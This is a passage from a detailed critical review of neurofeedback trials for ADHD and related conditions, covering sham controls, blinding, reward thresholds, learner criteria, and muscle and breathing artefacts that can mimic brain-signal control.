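The difference in medication use is harder to dismiss than most secondary findings. Families and site staff remained blind until after the 25-month assessments, so they could not have knowingly favoured real training. A decision to medicate a child may also reflect trouble at school or at home that a questionnaire misses. But medication was one of many secondary measures, and with enough measures one is likely to differ by chance. In a sham arm of about 50 children, the gap at 25 months is about nine children. If real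 training had reduced the need for drugs by improving attention, the improvement should also have shown up in parents' ratings of the children off medication, where any sign of it was slight. Medication would be worth testing as the main outcome of another trial, but this difference is not enough to establish a specific effect.

The team concluded that most of the improvement was non-specific. They suspected that the sessions had worked as a kind of behavioural therapy, because the improvement lasted two years and resembled the results of established treatments in an earlier large ADHD study.

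### Adults in Germany and boys in a scanner

Schönenberg, Wiedemann and colleagues (2017), in *Neurofeedback, sham neurofeedback, and cognitive-behavioural group therapy in adults*, assigned 118 adults with ADHD to one of three treatments. The first group had 30 sessions of real theta/beta training over 15 weeks. The second had 15 sham sessions followed by 15 real ones. The third had 12 sessions of group therapy, which taught skills such as planning and time management. The neurofeedback was triple-blind, meaning that the participants, trainers and assessing clinicians did not know whose feedback was real. The participants did not know that there was a sham, because the researchers had told them only that they would receive neurofeedback or group therapy.

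Self-reported symptoms fell substantially in all three groups, with no significant difference between treatments. The estimated difference between real and sham neurofeedback was −0.89, with a 95% interval from −2.14 to 0.37. *Treating ADHD with Suggestion*, by Thibault, Veissière and colleagues, gives the changes within each group as d = 1.0 for real feedback and d = 1.5 for sham, so the sham group, if anything, did better. Group therapy, which used no electrodes, did about as well as either.

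The theta/beta ratio also did not change significantly during the trial, according to an appraisal by the National Elf Service, a website that assesses health research. In the terms of the invented trial above, neither the proxy signal nor the target state differed between the arms.

The appraisal also criticises the decision to give the sham group real feedback in the second half, which meant the trial ended up comparing 30 real sessions with 15. Only the measurements at eight weeks compare real feedback with a pure sham, when the sham group had improved the least. The groups did not differ significantly in how they changed over time, and the people with half as many real sessions ended up at least as well off, though a supporter of neurofeedback could reasonably see a hint of a specific effect in the eight-week results.

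One possible objection to these results is that scalp electrodes are too crude. In a trial reported in 2022, researchers at King's College London tested fMRI neurofeedback in 88 boys with ADHD, aged 10 to 18. They trained the right inferior frontal cortex, a region that helps people stop themselves from acting and tends to be underactive in ADHD. In four one-hour scanner sessions, each boy tried to make a cartoon figure with a rocket fly into space. The 44 boys in the active arm moved the figure with activity in their own right inferior frontal cortex. For the other 44, the software replayed data from an earlier boy in the active arm.

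After treatment, the boys' average parent-rated ADHD symptom score, adjusted for baseline, was 30.6 with real feedback and 28.7 with sham feedback. Lower scores are better, so the difference favoured the sham, but it was small and not statistically significant. The standard errors imply a 95% interval from about 6 points in favour of the sham to about 2 points in favour of real feedback. On a scale that runs to 54, this makes a substantial benefit unlikely.

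Two secondary outcomes differed significantly after treatment, both in favour of the sham arm. Parents rated the boys in that arm as less irritable, and the boys were better at holding back a response in a computer task (they succeeded 55% of the time, against 48.5% in the active arm). Both differences had disappeared six months later. The researchers measured so many outcomes that it would be rash to conclude from these two that real feedback did harm, or to make much of the medication finding.

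The scans did show a difference in the proxy signal, with more activity across the sessions in the active arm than in the sham arm in most of the affected parts of the trained region. But activity did not climb from one run to the next, and boys whose activity rose more did not improve more (the correlation with symptom change was 0.001). The researchers suggest that the sham may have trained some of the same activity as the real feedback, because boys who try hard to concentrate on a rocket exercise the brain's self-control regions whether or not the rocket responds. Training a different region in the control group would have given a sharper contrast. The same team's earlier trial used such a control, and boys who trained the frontal region looked better at follow-up, but that trial had only 31 participants.

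### Estimates from raters near to and far from the treatment

Individual trials are small enough to miss a modest benefit, so it helps to pool them. The European ADHD Guidelines Group has done this three times, most recently in the 2025 analysis by Westwood and colleagues. Because many of the pooled trials had no sham arm, the group sorted the symptom ratings by how likely the rater was to know who had been treated.

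For each trial, the analysts picked the rating by the person closest to the treatment, usually a parent if the child trained at home or a teacher if the child trained at school. They also looked for a "probably blinded" rating, which could come from a teacher who had little to do with treatment at a research clinic, an independent classroom observer, or a parent in a trial with a sham arm. If a trial had several such ratings, they took the one that seemed best blinded.

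They then divided the target difference between the neurofeedback and control groups by the standard deviation at the start, which puts different rating scales into the same units. Positive numbers favour neurofeedback.

| Analysis | Raters closest to the treatment | Probably blinded raters |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 2016 | 0.26 to 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.17 |
| 2025 | 0.19 to 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.04 |

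In 2013 the blinded estimate was about half the unblinded one and no longer statistically significant. By 2016 the blinded estimates were close to zero. The 2013 figures cover only total symptoms, while the ranges for later years also include separate results for inattention and hyperactivity.

The 2025 analysis covers 38 randomised trials with 2,472 participants. Twenty of these trials, with 1,207 participants, had probably blinded ratings of total symptoms, and their combined estimate was 0.04 standard deviations (95% interval −0.10 to 0.18). If scores on a 54-point scale have a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate amounts to less than half a point and the upper limit to less than two. The search for trials ended in July 2023, so the analysis excludes newer ones such as *A double‐blind randomized controlled trial of personalized upper‐alpha neurofeedback in children* (Wang, Hui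 and colleagues, 2026), which was conducted in Hong Kong with 48 children.

A gap between close and distant raters looks like bias, but it could also arise because parents and teachers see children in different places. Neurofeedback may improve behaviour at home, where teachers would not see it. Westwood and colleagues could not test this, because most trials delivered the treatment in one setting and assessed the children in another. Sham-controlled trials deal with the problem better. In the trial by Arnold and colleagues, parents who saw their children at home every day did the rating in both arms, without knowing which treatment their child had received. They reported large improvements in both arms and could not tell the two groups apart.

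One of the two more favourable results in the 2025 analysis came from nine trials that used well-established "standard" protocols, where the blinded estimate was 0.21 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.40). We would expect this if poor training had diluted the overall average. Westwood and colleagues doubt that such a small benefit matters to patients, and they did not find it when they analysed inattention and hyperactivity separately. The nine trials also mixed different kinds of neurofeedback, so it is unclear which protocol produced the benefit.

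The other exception was processing speed, meaning how quickly people complete simple mental tasks. The estimate was 0.35, but the interval ran from 0.01 to 0.69 and results varied considerably between trials. Six of the 15 estimates came from three trials with overlapping comparison groups, which may have inflated the result. The analysts also tested attention, inhibition and two kinds of working memory, and found no significant benefit for any. The effect on processing speed may be real, but it could well disappear in the next analysis.

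### Did the thresholds reward failure?

Supporters of neurofeedback make the serious objection that many of the trials never trained anybody. The argument began with a Dutch study of 41 children with ADHD, *A Randomized Placebo-Controlled Trial of Electroencephalographic (EEG) Neurofeedback in Children* (van Dongen-Boomsma, Vollebregt and colleagues, 2013), which found no advantage for real feedback over a placebo version. The study's software automatically adjusted its thresholds to keep the rate of reward high. In *The Problem of Patient Heterogeneity and Lack of Proper Training*, Cannon and colleagues (2014) objected that rewarding children 80% of the time ruled out any significant learning.

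Pigott, Cannon and Trullinger (2021), in *The Fallacy of Sham-Controlled Neurofeedback Trials*, extended the objection to six sham-controlled trials that had checked for learning and found none. Pigott and colleagues blamed training methods that broke the basic rules of operant conditioning, and concluded that the trials had "compared two forms of false-feedback".

Automatic thresholds can reward a child just as often when the child's theta/beta ratio gets worse. Suppose the ratio averages 5.0 on Monday and varies from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 0.5. To reward the child 80% of the time, the software rewards ratios below about 5.4. On Tuesday the child is tired and the ratio averages 5.6, so the software raises the threshold to about 6.0. A moment at 5.8 now earns a reward, although it would have earned nothing on Monday.

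*What learning theories can teach us in designing neurofeedback treatments* contrasts this with shaping, the usual way to teach an animal or a person a difficult skill. A swimming teacher breaks the skill into steps, from getting over a fear of water to staying afloat in the deep end for ten minutes, and rewards the pupil for reaching each one. Neurofeedback has no agreed steps or final goal.

The Dutch researchers answered their critics in *Dr van Dongen-Boomsma and Colleagues Reply* (Van Dongen-Boomsma, 2014), pointing out that the 80% applied to each training target separately and that a child had to meet all the targets at once. With two unrelated targets, such as lowering theta and raising beta, the overall rate would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Because the targets overlapped, the true rate lay between 64% and 80%.

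That correction is fairly minor, and the reply's point about learning matters more. Saved recordings from some of the active arm's sessions showed that the children had not managed to change their brain activity as intended, so both sides agree on this. But the children whose symptoms improved had not changed their brain activity in the trained direction either, so something else must have helped them. The Dutch team added that if it is essential to show that patients have learned before judging the treatment, it is odd that favourable clinical studies so seldom do so.

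The phrase "false-feedback" is also too strong. Even with an automatic threshold, rewards in the active arm depend on the child's brain signal. In any short stretch, the system rewards all but the worst fifth of moments, which is information a child could learn from. It can't, however, hold the child to the previous day's standard. GRPO has much the same limitation, but language models trained with it do raise their scores.

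The National Elf Service raises a related objection to the German trial, which also rewarded people about 80% of the time. It suggests that sham participants may have learned almost as much as the active arm, because the borrowed rewards would have matched what they deserved 64% of the time by coincidence. The 64% figure is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Sham participants were rewarded 80% of the time after good and bad moments alike, so the rewards could not teach them which moments were good.

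Defenders of neurofeedback disagree about whether automatic thresholds prevent learning. In EEG Info's *Neurofeedback: Significance for Psychiatry*, a practitioner who helped to introduce these thresholds calls it "simply absurd" to blame them for a failed protocol. The post estimates that most practitioners have used systems with this feature since the early 1990s, and treats their clinical success as beyond question. If automatic thresholds do prevent learning, most of the patients those practitioners helped must have improved for non-specific reasons. Otherwise, the sham-controlled trials gave the treatment a fair test.

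Researchers also disagree about what neurofeedback teaches. *Evaluation of Neurofeedback Learning in Patients with ADHD*, a systematic review, notes that many now see it at least partly as learning a skill through conscious effort and practice, and only partly as conditioning. On that view, a person's motivation and temperament may matter more, and the schedule of rewards less, than Pigott and colleagues suppose.

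Westwood and colleagues separately analyzed the trials in which the brain signal had changed significantly in the intended direction. If poor training fully explained the negative results, the blinded estimate should have been higher in these trials, but it was much the same. This comparison rests on only five trials, so it is suggestive at best.

Pigott and colleagues are right that a trial in which nobody learned to control their theta/beta ratio cannot show that the ratio is irrelevant to attention. Their objection is a much weaker defense of neurofeedback as a treatment, because the trials tested the sort of training that patients paid for. Evidence that a better sort would work has to come from trials of that training.

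### Was the sham itself a treatment?

Other critics conclude that the sham arm cannot have been a sham because the children in it improved. Schummer and Sguigna (2024) call for retraction in their critical review of the trial by Arnold and colleagues. Schummer is a retired director of a treatment centre for attention disorders. Much of the review consists of unproven accusations against the researchers and the journal, but they make one point worth taking seriously. The display responded to muscle tension, so children in the sham arm were receiving feedback that taught them to relax, and an earlier study had found that muscle feedback alone reduces ADHD symptoms. Trainers also asked every child about sleep and food at each session, and handed out a list of recommended breakfasts.

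All of this may well have helped. But the children in the active arm had the same muscle feedback and breakfast advice plus the brain training, so they should have done better if the brain training added anything. The exception is if the shared parts of the treatment had already produced nearly all the possible improvement, which would be a case of the non-additive effects described in the last section. An average improvement of 1.5 standard deviations makes that conceivable. Even so, parents could reasonably ask why they should pay for brain training if relaxation and breakfast are enough.

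Schummer and Sguigna also say that a sham should by definition have no real effect, but researchers include one because they expect non-specific effects.

Thibault and colleagues, who are among the best-known sceptics of neurofeedback, argue that people improve through behavioural therapy and suggestion. Children practise sitting still when a trainer tells them that fidgeting will spoil an expensive brain recording, which amounts to behavioural therapy. The rest, they argue, is suggestion. In a pilot experiment, researchers offered nine children with ADHD encouraging suggestions about focus and confidence while the children lay in a disused MRI scanner that they knew was switched off. Parents reported improvement in eight of the nine. The experiment shows how easily an impressive machine and a hopeful parent can produce a favourable report, but it is only weak evidence that suggestion works,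 because it had no control group and the parents knew what had happened.

### A sham-controlled study with a positive result

Despite the many negative findings, at least one sham-controlled trial of neurofeedback has come out positive. *Neurofeedback-Linked Suppression of Cortical β Bursts Speeds Up Movement Initiation* (He, Everest-Phillips and colleagues, 2020) studied 20 healthy people aged 18 to 21. It targeted short bursts of beta activity over the part of the brain that controls movement. People tend to react more slowly just after such bursts, and unusually strong ones accompany the stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease.

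In each trial, a basketball drifted across the screen for four seconds and dropped a little whenever the software detected a burst. In some trials the participants tried to keep it up, and in others they only watched, which gave each person a baseline. A signal came two or three seconds after the ball disappeared, and they then pinched their finger and thumb together as fast as they could. Ten people saw a ball that followed their own brain activity. For the other ten, it followed old recordings of people at rest, adjusted so that the ball dropped less often when the participants were trying to keep it up. Neither the participants nor the experimenter knew who was in which group, and the participants did not know that a sham group existed.

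With real feedback, bursts became less frequent when people tried to suppress them, and average reaction time fell from 0.349 seconds to 0.319. In the sham group it fell from 0.336 to 0.328, which was not significant. Real feedback therefore did better than sham on both the proxy (bursts) and the target (reaction time), with reaction time falling about 22 milliseconds more. Within individuals, reactions also tended to be slower when bursts had taken up more of the preceding seconds.

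Gaming is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers recorded forearm muscle activity and found no sign that people were moving to control the ball. A force sensor measured the reaction times, so the outcome was also well protected from bias.

The study also bears on the dispute about rewards. He and colleagues set the threshold at the start of each run so that a quarter of the readings from a resting brain would count as bursts. A person who did nothing would therefore have seen the ball hold steady about 75% of the time, close to the reward rates that Cannon and colleagues thought too high for learning. Yet people learned within the first day, so a high reward rate does not by itself prevent learning. Keeping the threshold fixed during a run may matter more, because anyone who suppressed more bursts then saw the ball stay higher.

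The result needs repeating with more people. Each participant trained both sides of the brain, and the researchers analysed the 20 people as if they were 40 independent cases. They justified this by showing that success on one side did not correlate significantly with success on the other, but that check included only ten people, too few for even a correlation of 0.6 to reach significance. Treating related measurements as independent makes results look more certain than they are, and the key comparison of reaction times (p = .018) was not far below the usual .05 threshold. Speeding up a pinch a few seconds after training is also a far more modest goal than improving attention at school for months.

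He and colleagues at least compared everyone they had assigned to the two groups. *EEG-Neurofeedback Targeting Gamma Oscillations at the Parieto-Occipital Region Reduces Pain Perception*, another sham-controlled study, reports less pain after people trained a faster brain rhythm, but that finding comes from comparing only the 23 people in the active arm who succeeded in raising the rhythm, about half of the total, with 23 matched people from the sham arm. People who succeed may differ from the others in unmeasured ways that also affect how they feel pain, and matching cannot remove those differences.

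## Can people control the signal while the target state stays the same?

Supporters of neurofeedback blame many of its negative results on training that never taught people to change their brain signal. This objection largely doesn't apply to the Hong Kong trial by Wang and colleagues. Most children who received real feedback learned to change the signal, yet their symptoms improved no more than those of children who received sham feedback.

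### An alpha rhythm fitted to each child

Wang and colleagues trained the upper part of the alpha rhythm because they think alpha activity helps the brain shut out distractions. The frequency at which alpha peaks varies from person to person and can shift between sessions, so a fixed band may miss it. Before every session, software located the child's peak. The child then had to raise activity in the band from the peak to 2 cycles per second above it, relative to activity in the band from 6 to 1 cycles per second below it. For a child with a peak at 9 cycles per second, that meant raising the band from 9 to 11 relative to the band from 3 to 8.

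The children watched an aeroplane cross a screen. It flew forward only when this ratio rose, and muscle activity in the face and neck moved it up and down. In the sham arm, another child's EEG drove the forward movement, but the children's own muscles still controlled the plane's height. Children in both arms therefore got some real feedback on muscle tension, as in the trial by Arnold and colleagues. Each child attended eight one-hour sessions over four weeks and spent 30 to 40 minutes of each session on the task.

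During a training run, the ratio rose by an average of 26% with real feedback and 6% with sham feedback. The arms also differed greatly in how much the ratio rose over the eight sessions (d = 1.8, 95% interval 1.0 to 2.7). In the active arm, 21 of the 26 children (80.7%) met the trial's criterion for a *learner*, compared with 8 of the 22 (36.4%) in the sham arm. Children learned even though the software kept adjusting the reward threshold to each child's recent performance, which critics say prevents learning.

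Parents rated symptoms on a scale from −3 to 3, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms. The average score started at about 1 and fell by 0.44 points in the active arm and 0.42 in the sham arm. The proxy signal differed between the arms but the target state did not, a pattern that can reveal signal gaming. Six months later, ratings from the 34 families still taking part also showed no significant difference between the arms.

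Blinding is not a serious worry here. Parents guessed their child's arm correctly in 27 of 48 cases, and staff in 29. The researchers pooled the two arms to calculate Bang's index, which could hide failed blinding in one of them. But failed blinding would normally make real feedback look better than it is, and real feedback showed no advantage.

### How much benefit the trial could have missed

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. On the parents' scale, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.26 points in favour of real feedback to about 0.23 in favour of the sham. The sham arm improved by 0.42 points, so real feedback probably did not double that improvement, but it could have increased it by half.

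Wang and colleagues calculate that the smallest difference they could reliably detect was d = 0.83, a large effect. They argue that low statistical power is unlikely to fully explain the null result, because the difference they observed was so small. That is not very reassuring in a trial of this size. They would have needed about 64 children per arm to detect an effect of 0.5, and about 390 per arm to detect an effect of 0.2, which is roughly what Westwood and colleagues found for standard protocols.

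The children who received real feedback improved more than the sham group on two tests of speed. In a timed pegboard test with their non-preferred hand, they placed 1.5 more pegs than before training, while the sham group placed 0.2 more. They also responded faster in a computer test of attention. Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

But the arms did not differ significantly with the preferred hand, with both hands together or in assembling small parts. On the computer test, the active arm did not get better at telling targets from non-targets or make fewer false responses. The children seem to have become quicker without becoming more attentive. A computer timed the responses, so parents' hopes cannot explain the result, and Westwood and colleagues also found a possible benefit for processing speed. The gain in speed is worth testing again, although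 parents who seek treatment for ADHD presumably want more than faster reactions.

### Who counts as a learner

In the Hong Kong trial, a child counted as a learner if the ratio was higher in the last session than in the first. If nobody learned and the ratio merely fluctuated, about half the children would pass this test. In the sham arm, 8 of 22 passed, which is compatible with that. Some of the 21 learners in the active arm must therefore have passed by luck. If every child who truly learned passed, and the rest passed at a rate between 36% and 50%, then 16 to 18 of the 26 children in the active arm learned, which is still most of them but fewer than the 21 counted.

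Wang and colleagues describe their learning rate as much higher than in earlier trials of standard protocols. The comparison is hard to interpret because studies use such different criteria for learning. Zuberer, Brandeis and Drechsler (2015), in *Are treatment effects of neurofeedback training in children with ADHD*, reviewed 15 studies that examined learning and found that researchers often seemed to choose their cut-offs ad hoc. Some split the children at the median, which classes half of them as good learners regardless of how much they learned. Another team kept training each child until the child's brain activity looked normal, so every child succeeded.

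The study by Janssen and colleagues shows how much the criterion for learning matters within a single group of children. They fitted a line to each child's theta and beta activity over about 30 sessions and called a child a learner only if the line had a statistically significant slope in the trained direction.

| Criterion | Share who met it |
|---|---|
| Hong Kong: ratio higher in last session than first, real feedback | 81% |
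| Hong Kong: the same, sham feedback | 36% |
| Janssen and colleagues: beta rose over sessions at all | 74% |
| Janssen and colleagues: beta rose significantly over sessions | 53% |
| Janssen and colleagues: theta fell over sessions at all | 61% |
| Janssen and colleagues: theta fell significantly over sessions | 39% |
| Janssen and colleagues: theta fell significantly within sessions | 11% |

The Hong Kong criterion resembles the looser ones in this table, and by those looser criteria the Dutch children did nearly as well at raising beta. The sham arm's low score is therefore better evidence than the 81% alone that the Hong Kong training worked.

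On average, the Dutch children raised their beta activity by about a sixth over the training. Their average theta activity did not change, because 15 children lowered it significantly while 7 raised it. Some of the 15 may have lowered theta because they were getting older. Theta declines through childhood, with a drop at around age nine, and the children were just under ten on average. Very few of them could lower theta within a session, which they should have been able to do if they had learned to control it.

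Neither theta nor beta learning was related to symptom improvement, as rated by either parents or teachers. With 38 children, the study could reliably detect only a fairly strong correlation, of about 0.44 or more. It doesn't rule out a weak link, though a stronger one would be expected if the treatment works by changing these rhythms.

### Why learners and non-learners make a poor comparison

One way to test neurofeedback is to ask whether people who learned to control the signal improved more than those who didn't. *Neurofeedback Learning Is Skill Acquisition but Does Not Guarantee Treatment Benefit* (Veilahti, Kovarskis and Cowley, 2021) made this comparison in 23 adults with ADHD after about 40 training sessions. Some trained their theta/beta ratio and others a rhythm of 12 to 15 cycles per second. By a criterion similar to the strict Dutch one, 11 were learners and 12 were not.

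The learners got worse on some measures of attention. Their score for telling targets from non-targets fell from 5.65 to 4.86, while the non-learners' score rose from 4.74 to 5.51. The learners' reaction times also became more erratic, and the non-learners' became steadier. Taken at face value, these results suggest that learning to control the signal harmed people's attention.

A more likely explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. The learners began with better scores on the attention test, and extreme scores tend to move toward the average on retesting, which could explain some of the change. On the target score, the groups nearly swapped places. The learners also reported fewer dissociative experiences, such as feeling detached from oneself, and somewhat more anxiety. When Veilahti and colleagues adjusted for differences in personality and mental health, the gap in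 attention was no longer statistically significant.

The same problem can make neurofeedback look better than it is. Trials randomly assign people to real or sham feedback, but they can't randomly assign who succeeds at the training. A child who can already sit still and concentrate will produce a cleaner recording and follow the trainer's advice more closely, and may well have improved without any training. Improvement may also cause success at the training, since a child whose attention is improving for some other reason, such as a better teacher, may find the training easier.

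Zuberer and colleagues argue that a sham arm cannot prove that brain control produced an improvement. They want researchers to show that people learned to control the signal and that this learning correlated with better outcomes. They are right about the sham arm, but a correlation between learning and improvement doesn't prove this either. Some studies in their review found such a correlation, others found none, and two found it only among the good learners.

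Splitting people into learners and non-learners after a trial also creates many possible comparisons. In *A randomized-controlled neurofeedback trial in adult attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, 26 adults trained slow shifts in their EEG, 21 trained a signal recorded with near-infrared light, and 20 received feedback on muscle activity. All three groups improved equally. The researchers found a difference in overall symptoms only after they separated learners from non-learners. The difference appeared at follow-up, between people who had learned with the near-infrared method and people who had failed to learn with EEG. Those two groups differed in both treatment and success, so the comparison cannot show which mattered.

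Random assignment allows a fairer calculation because it compares everyone assigned to real feedback with everyone assigned to the sham, so it doesn't matter that learners may be calmer or more motivated to begin with. In Hong Kong, real feedback increased the share of learners by 44 percentage points and reduced symptoms by an extra 0.02 points. If feedback can affect symptoms only through learning, each additional learner improved by 0.02 / 0.44, or about 0.04 points. This estimate is very imprecise. Dividing the limits of the interval for the symptom difference by 0.44 gives a range from about 0.6 points of benefit to 0.5 points of harm for each additional child who learned.

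The best evidence that learned control can help comes from *Neurofeedback of Slow Cortical Potentials in Children with Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, a trial of 150 children aged 7 to 9. Half practiced controlling slow shifts in their EEG for 25 sessions, and the rest practiced shoulder-muscle coordination. Only the EEG group learned to regulate its brain activity. Parents reported a larger improvement in that group (a difference of 0.17 points, 95% interval 0.02 to 0.3), but teachers did not. Perhaps the training helped only at home, or parents expected more from brain training than from shoulder training.

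### Muscles that look like brain activity

Someone who learns to control a neurofeedback signal may not have learned to control the brain activity it is meant to measure. In *Beware*, Paluch, Jurewicz and colleagues (2017) trained 14 healthy adults to raise their beta activity over eight sessions. They warn that when muscle activity contaminates the feedback, training will probably reinforce whichever part of the mixed signal is easiest to control, and most people have had far more practice controlling their muscles than their beta activity.

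A very small amount of muscle activity is enough to earn a reward. The Dutch children's average beta activity was 0.67 at the start of a session and 0.75 during training. An increase of that size lowers the trained index by about 11%, enough for two credits at the 10% level. The software would have awarded those credits even if the increase had come from a slightly tense forehead.

Janssen and colleagues suspect that some children may have raised their measured beta activity by tensing their muscles too subtly for anyone to notice, although the trainers had told them not to. Beta activity rose during training but not in the one-minute recordings before each session, when the children had nothing to gain from tensing. The same pattern could arise if children learned to produce beta activity on demand without changing how their brains worked the rest of the time.

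In *Train Your Brain?*, another EEG study, the researchers found that one participant was using facial muscles to raise the rewarded rhythm. They removed the muscle activity from the recordings before analysing them, but the participant had already trained with feedback from the uncleaned signal.

Sometimes people learn to control the artefact in a more useful direction. Zuberer and colleagues describe a study in which children with ADHD failed to learn control of their EEG but became significantly better at keeping their muscles quiet. Learning to sit still may have been useful to them, but it had nothing to do with the brain activity the researchers were trying to train.

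Muscle tension is a less likely explanation for the Hong Kong result. The software removed artefacts from the signal as the children trained, and muscles contaminate alpha less than they contaminate beta. Eye movements are harder to dismiss because they add power at low frequencies. If the software left some of that power in the signal, a child could have raised the ratio by keeping their eyes still. But the simplest explanation is that the children changed their alpha activity and this did little for their symptoms.

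### Breathing in the scanner

The fMRI signal depends on blood flow, which people can change through their breathing. Breathing hard while lying still lowers the carbon dioxide in the blood, which reduces blood flow to the brain and may lower the fMRI signal. This looks like successful control of a brain region to someone watching the display.

Marxen, Jacob and colleagues trained 32 healthy adults to raise and lower activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion (*Amygdala Regulation Following fMRI-Neurofeedback without Instructed Strategies*, 2016). Participants had to move dots left or right, and nobody suggested how. The written instructions told them to use a purely mental strategy, breathe normally and keep still, but 13 of the 32 named changes in body tension or breathing among their most successful strategies.

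Many of them probably didn't think of this as cheating. One of the most successful participants reported that the dots moved left after an unintentional deep breath. Anyone who notices such a connection will find it hard to ignore. A person who calms down by thinking about a holiday will also breathe more slowly without trying to manipulate anything. Because emotions change breathing in this way, Marxen and colleagues kept these participants in the analysis.

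After three training sessions, the participants could raise and lower the signal without feedback, with an effect of d = 0.43. It is unclear how much of this came from breathing. Among the 27 people with usable recordings, those whose breathing differed more between the two tasks tended to show better control (a correlation of −0.45, negative because they breathed more heavily when lowering the signal). But this result depended on a few extreme cases, and when the researchers used ranks instead of raw values, the correlation shrank to −0.18 and was no longer significant. One person's breathing changed by 22% and the signal changed across much of the brain, while another's changed by 44% without any such effect. The team concluded that their estimate of 0.43 was "generous".

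The experiment had no sham group. Marxen and colleagues considered one unnecessary because moving the dots left meant raising amygdala activity for about half the participants and lowering it for the others. Any natural tendency to produce more activity when thinking "left" would therefore cancel out. This control shows that people used the feedback, but not what they learned from it, since breathing, like muscle tension, can push a signal in either direction.

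### Why equal effects do not settle the matter

Researchers can reduce these artefacts while a person is training. For example, they can subtract the signal recorded in parts of the brain that contain no nerve cell bodies, or use a chest belt to estimate the effect of breathing. In *Quality and denoising in real‐time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback*, Heunis, Lamerichs and colleagues (2020) found that fewer than a third of 128 fMRI neurofeedback studies reported the standard steps for cleaning the signal.

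Neurofeedback studies still report corrections for breathing and heartbeat inconsistently. Zhang, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological artefact control in real-time fMRI neurofeedback*, found that 71 of 227 studies (31.3%) reported making such corrections during training. That count includes studies that only told participants to breathe steadily, and the amygdala experiment shows that such an instruction may achieve little. Excluding those studies lowers the share to between 25% and 28%. Only six studies used recordings of participants' breathing or pulse to correct the feedback as it appeared. Some studies that reported no correction may still have made one.

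If breathing accounts for much of people's success, correcting for it should lower their measured success. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 47 studies that compared real feedback with a sham and measured activity in a brain region. At the end of training, the average advantage of real feedback was d = 0.73 in studies that corrected for breathing and d = 0.68 in studies that did not.

The result should reassure researchers who worry that correcting the signal makes it too difficult to control. People can evidently learn with a corrected signal, and success in fMRI neurofeedback is unlikely to come entirely from changes in breathing.

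The similar effects do not show that the uncorrected studies trained the brain. Each study measured success on its own signal, so if people in one study learned to control a brain region and people in another learned to control their breathing, both studies could find an effect of about 0.7. Zhang and colleagues think something like this is happening, but their data do not establish it, because the two effects would also be similar if breathing made little difference in most studies. The studies also trained different brain regions in different kinds of people, and they were not randomly assigned to use correction. The estimate is fairly imprecise too, since the intervals around the two averages allow correction to reduce the effect by about 0.3 or increase it by about 0.4.

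Analysing the same recordings with and without correction is more informative. Zhang and colleagues did this in an earlier study of the connection between the frontal cortex and the striatum, a region deep in the brain. The groups differed significantly in the trained signal, but the difference disappeared when the researchers corrected for breathing and heartbeat. Measurements of connections are especially vulnerable because a deep breath can change the signal in many regions at once, making them seem to work together.

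The review covers only control of the signal, because too few studies reported enough data on symptoms. Zhang and colleagues predict that people who achieve the same degree of control will benefit more if their feedback was corrected. This would be a good test of whether the intended brain activity matters. The prediction could fail if the treatment works partly as what the review calls "expensive breathing training". Slow breathing may calm an anxious patient, and correcting for it would remove that benefit.

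### Feeling successful

People may also feel better simply because they believe they are succeeding. *Subjective regulation success mediates the influence of neurofeedback performance on mood* (Klöbl, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Vienna with 25 healthy adults, 20 of whom completed all six scanner sessions. In each session, the participants tried to lower activity in the amygdala, lower activity in a second region linked to depression, and raise activity in both. They saw three colours and a moving bar, and did not know what each colour meant. After each session, they rated their success and filled in a mood questionnaire.

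The participants did not get consistently better at any of the three tasks, but they saw more positive feedback in some sessions than in others, and rated themselves as more successful in those sessions. Those who felt more successful reported better moods afterwards. The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between feedback and mood passed through perceived success. They found mediation in 11 of 12 combinations of task and mood scale, and 8 of these results remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

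People who felt successful tended to feel better whether their task was to lower or raise amygdala activity. If low activity itself improved mood, raising it should not have had the same benefit. The evidence that brain activity led to the change in mood was much weaker, with only one of the 12 full paths from brain activity through feedback and perceived success to mood remaining significant after correction.

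Like the comparison of learners and non-learners, the Vienna study did not control how successful people felt. Participants rated their success and their mood at about the same time, so a good mood could have made them judge their performance more kindly. The study was also small, exploratory and single-blind, and its healthy volunteers had limited room to feel less depressed. The researchers had planned to include a yoked-feedback group but lacked the resources.

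An earlier experiment that Klöbl and colleagues cite provides better evidence of cause, because its researchers manipulated apparent success. They gave people with depression an intravenous placebo and showed them fake brain signals of different strengths, supposedly produced by the infusion. Participants reported better moods after seeing stronger signals, a benefit that a sham arm with yoked feedback would also receive.

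## Does more training bring more change in the target?

Treatments that work usually work better, up to a point, when people get more of them. If neurofeedback improves attention by changing a brain signal, 30 sessions of real feedback should help more than 10. Researchers measure the amount of training, or *dose*, in sessions for people and in training steps or distance from the starting model for language models. A dose-response check tests whether the target state changes more as the dose rises.

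The check needs a sham arm because more sessions also bring more encouragement, more practice at sitting still and more time to grow up. Suppose children with real feedback improve by 6 points on a symptom scale after 10 sessions, 8 after 20 and 11 after 30. If the sham arm improves by 5, 6 and 7 points, the difference between the arms grows from 1 to 2 to 4, as expected if the feedback itself were helping. But if the sham arm improves by 5, 7 and 10 points, the difference stays at 1, and the extra improvement comes from attending more sessions.

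The sham arm also helps explain a flat dose-response curve. If real feedback beats the sham by 4 points at every dose, the children probably learned what they could in the first few sessions. If real feedback doesn't beat the sham at any dose, it probably doesn't work.

### Who ends up with more sessions

In an ordinary clinic, the number of sessions depends on how the treatment is going. Long courses may look effective because patients who feel better keep coming, or useless because therapists stop once a patient has recovered and carry on with the harder cases.

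*Clinical and resting-state EEG changes following neurofeedback in adult refugees* (Askovic, Mascelloni and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinic in Sydney where 53 refugees with persistent symptoms of trauma had an average of 38.7 sessions, and 33 of them improved. The study included only people who had completed at least ten sessions and a second EEG, so it left out anyone who gave up early. Each one-hour visit combined 10 to 20 minutes of neurofeedback with trauma counselling, so a patient who had twice as much neurofeedback also had about twice as much counselling. Even if recovery rose steadily with the number of sessions, the counselling could be the cause.

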